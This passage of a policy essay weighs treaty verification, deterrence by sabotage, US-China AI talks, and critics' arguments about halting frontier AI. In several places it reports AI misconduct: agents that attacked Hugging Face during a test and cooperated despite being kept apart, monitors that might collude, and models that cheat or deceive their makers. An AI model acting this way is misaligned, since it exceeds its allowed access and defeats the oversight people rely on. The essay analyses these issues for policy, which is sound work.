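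Research is the hardest to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a separate workshop paper from June by the treaty's lead author, lists 28 possible methods for doing so. Eight are for finding or preventing secret projects, and 12 are for monitoring organisations that have declared themselves, such as today's AI companies. Five concern the use of declared chips, and three are meant to keep dangerous models and methods from spreading.

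Many of the ways to check compliance with an AI treaty have precedents. The US securities regulator gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for the whistleblower's family. American nuclear plants have had full-time government inspectors on site since 1978. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No country has ever used this power, so governments may hesitate to use even strong inspection rights against each other.

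AI could do some of the checking. A program could read a company's code and report only whether it contained forbidden research, so foreign inspectors wouldn't see trade secrets. But the inspectors would have to know that the company had given the program all its code and that nobody had fooled the program.

Scher cites a study of the methods used to build two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those methods with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. The draft treaty lets anyone keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, so much of this research could continue legally and without inspection. He knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers would eventually need more chips. If they used a monitored data centre, inspectors could notice an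 unfamiliar method in the code. Scher considers the most serious problem to be a group that also has a large secret data centre, because inspectors would then miss the method.

The restrictions could still accomplish a lot by deterring people from the research. Scher guesses informally that criminalizing it would cut effort to between 1% and 10% of its former level. If effort fell to 10% and progress fell in proportion, a compute limit with a tenfold margin would last about 21 years instead of 2.1. That estimate is fragile because once AI systems can do most AI research, a secret project needs chips but hardly any human experts, which leaves fewer people who could be questioned or might report it.

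Several weak checks can add up to a useful one. If four methods each had an independent 10% chance of exposing a violation, there would be a 34% chance that at least one succeeded, above the 25% needed in the game. But a state that hid a laboratory from satellites might also have chosen its staff carefully and supplied its own electricity, so the methods would probably fail together. Scher remains unsure how easy verification would be, and warns that governments could use the same methods to spy on opponents or suppress legitimate research.

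### Stopping countries that refuse

Even perfect inspections would cover only countries that let inspectors in. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China together to have enough influence to bring in nearly everyone else. The two countries could offer members security and access to computing for permitted uses, and keep chips and chip-making machinery from countries that stayed out. The treaty's threatened sanctions and disruption might well stop a small country that depends on imported chips, but they are much less likely to stop the United States or China.

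Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025 that the great powers could restrain each other without a treaty. They call the idea mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Any state that came close to superintelligence could expect a rival to sabotage the project secretly, then attack it through computer networks, and as a last resort bomb the data centre. They argue that states expecting this response would not try to build superintelligence.

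Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the idea deserves study but see several ways it could lead to war. States will protect their most important AI projects increasingly well, and may use AI to find and repair their weaknesses. If sabotage and cyberattacks stop working, only missiles are left. The threat also works only if every government understands it beforehand. A leader who thinks AI is an ordinary technology won't expect anyone to bomb a data centre over it and may go ahead.

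Mistakes are another danger. Suppose that one of 100 large data centres contains a forbidden project, and that intelligence agencies would flag that site 80% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. On average they would flag about six sites, and the chance that any flagged site contained the project would be only 14%. A government that bombed a site on that evidence would probably hit the wrong one, and the country it attacked might have nuclear weapons. Inspectors on the ground could rule out most of the other sites first, so enforcement is safer under an agreement that lets them in than without one.

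Deterrence would weaken as dangerous projects became smaller and easier to hide. It could also lead states to build AI systems that are good at overpowering an adversary. But an unrestrained race also carries a risk of war, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not claim to know which risk is greater.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September and agreed on a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI. They also agreed on a channel for their governments to alert each other to AI incidents, but the talks have not come close to inspections or sabotage. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to reveal.

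A channel could still prevent a war. If AI agents from an American company broke into Chinese infrastructure, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might mistake it for a deliberate attack. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how either government would now reassure the other. An investor in the same article asks whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would answer the call. The channel would do little about a danger that neither government had noticed.

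Before the next summit, Bessent described a wider purpose. He said the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that their interests would not always align. On 16 November, two days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls, including on overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, and China threatened countermeasures.

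Leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) met in Shenzhen, China, on 18 and 19 November, and Trump and Xi held their own talks on the second day. *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control. Trump told the APEC meeting that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", though he also said AI needed watching.

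The most specific result concerned war. Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC the next day that both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reports that no written statement from the talks included this. The two countries had already said publicly in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding is broader, but without a text nobody can say which operations are "major" or what a person must do to be "involved". An officer who approved every AI recommendation within seconds might count as involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clearly defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's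 recommendations.

It also doesn't limit AI development. Two governments could keep people in charge of their weapons and still race to build superintelligence in civilian laboratories.

Trump went further on 20 November, telling reporters that superintelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". KJZZ reports that he didn't say what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, but neither side announced a breakthrough. The two leaders expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. The talks have produced an agreement to talk, a way to report accidents and a promise about weapons, none of which requires either country to slow down.

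### Why neither government wants to slow down

Trump's main reason, which he also gives at home, is that the United States must keep its lead. China's position is less obvious, because Xi often talks about safety. In September he told Trump that the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to the Chinese account cited in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a report by the state news agency Xinhua that he again called at Shenzhen for AI to "remain under human control". But a government can want both control over AI and more capable AI, and Xi does not propose a limit on capability in either account.

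Chinese officials have rejected the American proposal for shared limits. When Amodei called for pacing in September, the Foreign Ministry dismissed the idea as fearmongering and the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, called it a Cold War playbook, according to The Brussels Times. Their suspicion has some basis. Amodei combined pacing with stricter export controls, partly to keep democracies as far ahead as possible. To Beijing, that looks like a request to stop while China is behind.

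China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, states that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI. It opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development and technological monopolies that disrupt AI supply chains. It also states that AI should stay under human control. On this view, China could accept safety rules that apply equally to everyone but not rules that preserve an American advantage. China also wants AI's economic benefits. In 2025 its cabinet, the State Council, adopted a plan to spread AI through industry, science and public services.

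The Brussels Times article adds reasons China might resist a limit that Chinese officials have not given. China is building power stations much faster than the United States, and can connect data centres to its grid without the local opposition that American companies face. If the article is right that China is also closing the gap with the United States, a limit now would restrict China just as its advantages began to matter.

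The game can include this grievance. Suppose China gets only 2.5 from mutual restraint, because it would stop in second place, while every other payoff stays the same. China would then gain by racing against a restrained United States whenever p was below 15%, instead of below 10%. A concession that raised the 2.5 back to 3 would return the threshold to 10%. The United States could, for example, offer more chips for use in inspected data centres. This would reduce its lead, and American politicians who fear China would find the offer hard to defend.

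### How a shared danger could still produce agreement

Supporters of an agreement reply that countries can reach one while they are still rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty during the Cold War. A superintelligence that escaped control would threaten the country that built it as much as that country's rival. China's Communist Party leaders, who allow no rival power at home, have little reason to welcome a superintelligence they can't control. Scher and colleagues expect leaders to find the political will for an agreement once they understand this danger.

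Leaders in both capitals would have to understand the danger, however, and know that the other side understood it too. The testing exchange that Bessent described could help with both. If American and Chinese experts ran the same tests and both found models that deceived their makers, each government would have evidence it trusted and would know that the other had seen it. But each would also have to reveal something about its best models, which gives both a reason to keep the exchange limited.

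The two governments could agree most easily on dangers from third parties. Neither wants terrorists to build biological weapons with AI or criminals to attack hospitals, and neither would fall behind the other by preventing this. They could start with shared rules on who may obtain the most dangerous models. These rules would do little about superintelligence itself, but they would give officials practice in exchanging sensitive information and inspectors a smaller task to learn on.

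Other governments can push for limits but have little leverage. In September the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, endorsed pacing, and eight EU member states called at the United Nations for control of frontier models. The Brussels Times sees no sign that this affected the Washington summit.

Most of the outside experts in these reports expect only modest results. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told the AFP news agency that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve talks. But Chan called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". His first point suggests that Trump might be less willing to talk if China caught up, which is when China's agreement would matter more.

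That forecast could change quickly if one incident frightened both countries. They would then need a way to check each other's compliance right away. Interviews and whistleblower rewards could begin almost immediately, but Scher expects checks on how chips are used to need considerable research first. If two leaders decided to stop AI development before that research was finished, they would have to rely on spies and trust. Governments can pay for the research now without agreeing to any limit.

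## Could a strong response be unnecessary or do harm?

Even a limit that every government followed would be a mistake if AI posed little danger, or if the limit did more harm than the systems it restricted would have done. Some critics reject a halt for these reasons, whether or not they think governments are competent.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the fullest case that drastic action is unnecessary. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. They expect AI to change society profoundly, but over decades and while people stay in control.

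They think the benefits and risks of AI come mainly from its adoption, which is slow, even though AI methods may improve quickly. Nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had barely raised productivity, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise work around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes are dangerous. One tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

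Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable indefinitely, but they deny that it must therefore gain power. An organisation can give a system access only to what its task requires, monitor it, and install automatic cut-offs. They expect companies to want such controls, because unreliable AI is bad for business. For example, Waymo, a cautious self-driving car company, pulled ahead, while its rival Cruise took more risks and lost its licence. A system that misread its instructions would also fail at minor jobs before anyone trusted it with important ones.

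A deceptive system might pass those early tests. These critics regard deception as an engineering problem that developers already test for, and they expect AI to help detect it. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could reveal whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the matter. But the astronomers had seven years to find out, whereas AI could become dangerous before researchers know whether the risk is real.

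They recommend a policy of resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when things go wrong. Governments would fund research on risks, require companies to report incidents, protect whistleblowers and strengthen defences. They reject restrictions on access, such as licences, export controls and bans on open models, because the knowledge is already widespread and enforcement would have to become ever harsher as costs fall. They also favour competition and open models, but admit that these could make a superintelligence harder to control, so they advise caution there and readiness to change course.

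AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the most aggressive adopters set the pace. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but the paper cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without involving their institutions. Another study found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in one year. These figures measure how many people use AI, not how heavily they rely on it, a distinction Narayanan and Kapoor had already drawn.

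The reply makes a stronger case about which adopters matter. AI Futures Project is mainly concerned with adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies use their latest models immediately, so caution in hospitals and factories would do little to slow recursive self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis. The July attack on Hugging Face also fits badly with their view that risk comes mainly from deployment, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test. But people contained the attack and the damage was limited, as advocates of resilience would hope.

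Narayanan and Kapoor make two testable predictions, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, disputes both. Its author does think Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong in doubting that AI will make the labour market unrecognisable by 2035.

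They have since clarified their thesis without retracting it. Interest in the essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published the next month, they warned that these new sympathisers might have misunderstood it, since one product reveals little about AI's long-term course. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* objects to the name because Narayanan's remarks in an interview suggest that AI will take over much of human work within a few decades. If so, he and the AI Futures Project disagree more about how fast AI will advance and whether people can control it than about how far it will go.

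### Narrow rules for measurable risks

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, takes the danger more seriously but still opposes broad restrictions. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay from July 2026, he imagines that AI has gone very badly and asks why. The cause could be misuse, loss of control, a few people seizing power, or a shift in world power towards authoritarian states. He thinks the most likely failure is a "hot mess" with no single cause.

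Reducing one of these dangers can make another worse. If only the government and a few trusted companies can use the best models, terrorists will have a harder time getting them, but everyone else will be less able to resist that government and those companies. Barak therefore wants restrictions to be narrow and to address "specific measurable risks" rather than hypothetical ones.

In cybersecurity, he expects AI to eventually help defenders more than attackers. Cheap programming would let companies fix flaws without giving up new features, and a small hospital could have AI security staff around the clock. He is less sure about biological weapons. He supports making models refuse dangerous questions about them, mainly to allow time for faster vaccines, earlier detection of viruses and better screening of DNA orders.

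His argument about loss of control relies on what he calls "bounded misalignment". Present models may cheat at a task or pursue it too eagerly, but he sees little sign that they secretly work towards unrelated goals. If that remains true, a company can use AI models to monitor one another. If three monitors each missed 20% of failures independently, all three would miss only 0.8%, but adding monitors would achieve nothing if they colluded.

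The July attack gives mixed evidence on this. The agents' motive came from their task, as Barak would expect. But hundreds of them cooperated even though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and agents that can organise an attack together might also be able to hide one.

Barak doesn't rule out that more capable models will scheme. He expects misalignment either to grow or to shrink as AI helps build its successors, and is optimistic that enough investment can make it shrink. If he is wrong, a regulator limited to measurable risks could act too late, because nobody can measure a danger that appears only in the next model until that model is trained. OpenAI would benefit from narrow rules, though Barak writes that his opinions are his own.

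### Defenders with the same tools

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks stories of AI catastrophe underrate people's ability to defend themselves. In the racing ending of *AI 2027*, an AI system kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Buterin objects in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the leading AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve, even though medicine in the scenario has cured cancer and ageing by 2029.

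He suggests that better air filtering and ventilation could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of four. Telling people as soon as they are infected could cut it by a further factor of three, and strengthening their immune systems by another factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. A disease as contagious as measles, where each case might otherwise infect 15 people, would then spread to fewer than one person per case and die out. These are his rough guesses, but he thinks even a defence that might only partly work could deter an AI from attacking.

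Buterin expects AI to let programmers find nearly all dangerous flaws before they release software. People could also run AI on their own devices to warn them of manipulation. These defences work only if the leading AI cannot hack everyone at once or control the information people rely on, and if local authorities keep control of physical security. Those conditions are unlikely to hold if one project gets far ahead, so he wants capable AI to spread widely. He fears a race to build a single dominant AI, even if the intentions are good.

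But the defending systems must stay loyal to people. *AI 2027* includes secret bargaining between rival AI systems. If every company's training methods had the same fault, adding more systems might only add more with bad goals. Buterin admits that his biological defences don't cover tiny killer drones or mirror life, artificial organisms built from mirror-image molecules.

He still favours slowing superintelligence. He thinks it would be safer if it arrived in ten years rather than three, and safer still in 30, and he prefers a treaty on the most advanced hardware with no military exemption. Installing air filters and rewriting insecure software would also take time. His argument is therefore mainly against restricting access to existing AI, and it gives governments something useful to do during a slowdown.

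### Power in fewer hands

A strong response could leave a few licensed companies selling models that everyone else depends on. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that attackers could then exploit the same flaw in many products, as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Outside researchers would also lose the access they need to find such flaws.

Barak worries more about governments. Officials can leak documents, refuse orders or resign, which limits what a government can do to its opponents. An AI workforce might do none of these things. He wants courts, legislators, journalists and ordinary citizens to have strong AI so they can watch the government, and that would be harder if the law reserved the best models for a few.

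The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* drew wide attention to the risk of an AI catastrophe, warns that the machinery needed to enforce a pause in AI development might push the world towards totalitarian rule. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists this among the ways a pause could backfire.

In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Mowshowitz calls it nonsense to describe the enforcement of chip controls as a global surveillance state, because the United States already enforces similar rules in many sectors. This is a good defense of export controls but a weaker one of MIRI's draft treaty, under which governments would also monitor researchers and search for clusters of a few dozen chips.

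Leaving the companies alone could concentrate power too. Plan A, the proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, lists concentrated power in companies and countries among the problems that the delay would allow time to solve, Axios reports. A ceiling that applied equally to everyone would at least stop any company from getting far ahead. In the *AI 2027* slowdown, by contrast, one company ends up with most of its rivals' computers.

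### Displaced work and accumulated chips

A pause might also move dangerous work instead of stopping it. Bostrom warns that development could go underground or to less cooperative states. If the law exempted national security, development could move from civilian laboratories to military ones, which are more secretive and might do alignment work less well. Buterin thinks the main risk comes from people close to the military, and he expects them to push hard for an exemption.

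Bostrom's list also includes a sudden jump in capability when a halt ends. Suppose that in each year of a three-year halt on training, companies double their stock of chips and training methods become three times as efficient. The first large training run after the halt could use eight times as many chips and methods 27 times as efficient, equivalent to 216 times as much compute. Without the halt, AI might have advanced just as far, but through several generations of models that people could test and get used to.

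Governments could avoid a single jump by raising the limit gradually. If they tripled the permitted effective compute every six months, the 216-fold gain would take about two and a half years. The backlog might also be smaller than in this example, because companies would have less reason to buy chips and fewer chances to test new methods at scale. The draft treaty's limits on research would shrink it further. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act appears to have no such general limits, so the danger of a jump would be greater when its pause ended.

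### What a year of delay costs

About 170,000 people die every day. A superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure most diseases and reverse ageing, so every year of delay could lead to deaths it would have prevented. Bostrom compares building it to a risky operation for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

His simplest model assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, they stop ageing and live 1,400 more years on average. If it goes badly, everyone dies immediately. Launching now rather than never raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, where x is the chance of disaster. That holds for any risk below about 97%. If success added only 20 years to the original 40, the limit would be 33%.

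But the alternative to launching now is usually to launch later. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes a second model, in which safety work reduces the risk over time while people continue to die of other causes. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is about eight months. If it starts at 50%, the best wait is 9.4 years.

In this model, people should launch once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), where m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5%, which gives the right average lifespan but far too many early deaths. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.76% of the world's population. Most people alive today are young enough to survive a delay of several years.

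The table shows how much this matters if the risk of catastrophe starts at 20%. The last column counts only humanity's survival and assumes that other disasters pose a 0.2% risk to it each year.

| AI risk halves every | Best wait at Bostrom's 2.5% death rate | Best wait at today's 0.76% death rate | Best wait if only humanity's survival counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3.2 years | 6.7 years | 10 years |
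| 5 years | 2.2 years | 10 years | 19 years |
| 10 years | None | 12 years | 28 years |

The delays in the middle column are slightly too long, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age. Even so, correcting the death rate lengthens Bostrom's short delays to close to the decade that Plan A calls for. His other assumptions also affect the result. For example, if people value future years less, discounting them by 3% annually, the best delay in his eight-month case becomes 2.6 years.

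The biggest choice is whose lives to count. Bostrom considers only people who already exist, though in what appears to be his own comment on the *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* post, he says he would not argue that this is the correct view. Counting future generations makes extinction far worse and can justify very long delays, as Bostrom showed in 2003. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs AI risk against other threats to humanity. Binder was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be worth accepting, but that is still far below 97%.

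Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent. Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. But he sums up its practical upshot as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards human-level AI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can study the finished system. Under many of his assumptions, the best pause at that stage lasts months or a few years.

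Häggström is right that the first half of this advice favours speed. The second half relies on companies being willing to pause when the rewards of continuing are greatest, and on the system being safe to study. A system can cause harm before launch, as the July attack showed.

A slowdown would also do less harm if people could get better medicine without superintelligence. Bostrom calculates that if ordinary medical progress were about to cut age-related decline by 90%, a 50-year wait would harm existing people less than a ten-year wait would without that progress. He doesn't estimate how likely such progress is. The draft treaty would still allow some AI that could help with medical research.

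A slowdown would not necessarily stop economic growth. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the economy in Plan A grows by about 85% in 2032–33, and governments use tradable permits for computing to limit growth to one doubling a year. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs, and the permits fund a citizens' dividend. The scenario is hypothetical, but it shows that its authors would limit the most capable systems and still expect enormous benefits from weaker ones.

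### Weighing errors that may be permanent

The case for a strong response depends on the chance of catastrophe and on whether people could recover from a mistaken policy. Suppose a halt would cut the risk of extinction by half, but had a 10% chance of creating a permanent tyranny that was half as bad as extinction. The halt would be worthwhile only if the original risk was above 10%. If people could instead overthrow the tyranny within a generation, making it only a twentieth as bad as extinction, the threshold would fall to 1%. These figures leave out any harm from the delay itself.

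Narayanan and Kapoor oppose basing policy on calculations like this. They argue that there is no record of similar events from which to estimate AI risk, so experts' figures can differ by orders of magnitude. They also argue that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief those people can reasonably reject. They favor policies that help, or at least do no harm, whichever view of AI is right. But a government that leaves dangerous development alone because the risk is uncertain is still gambling, and it may not be able to undo the result.

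The potential harms vary with the kind of restriction.

| Possible harm | Permanent ban | Temporary halt | Pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated power | Governments need strong enforcement powers indefinitely | Emergency powers may outlast the halt | Regulators need less power, but rules may favour large companies |
| Work moves elsewhere | The incentive grows as training becomes cheaper | The incentive is strong while the halt lasts | The incentive is weaker, because companies can keep developing |
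| Sudden jump in capability | Only if the ban collapses | Likely unless governments lift the limit in stages | Small, because capability keeps rising |
| Lost benefits | People never get what only superintelligence could provide | People wait as long as the halt lasts | People wait for a shorter time |

How governments impose the limit matters too. Bostrom prefers that a leading company use its lead to pause, because this needs no new enforcement powers and ends when rivals catch up. If rivals were only months behind, the pause would be short. A government moratorium could last much longer but would bring more bureaucracy and might push work towards the military. An international prohibition with good inspections could prevent that shift to the military, but if it covered every country, no one could continue the work, and the halt might become permanent.

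A pause could become permanent without anyone choosing a ban. Bostrom imagines a series of leaders who are neither old nor ill, each with good personal reasons to wait a little longer. Under Plan A, the pause could continue indefinitely if researchers never solved alignment. That would be the right choice if superintelligence remained too dangerous to build, but people would then suffer the harms of a permanent ban after agreeing only to a temporary halt.
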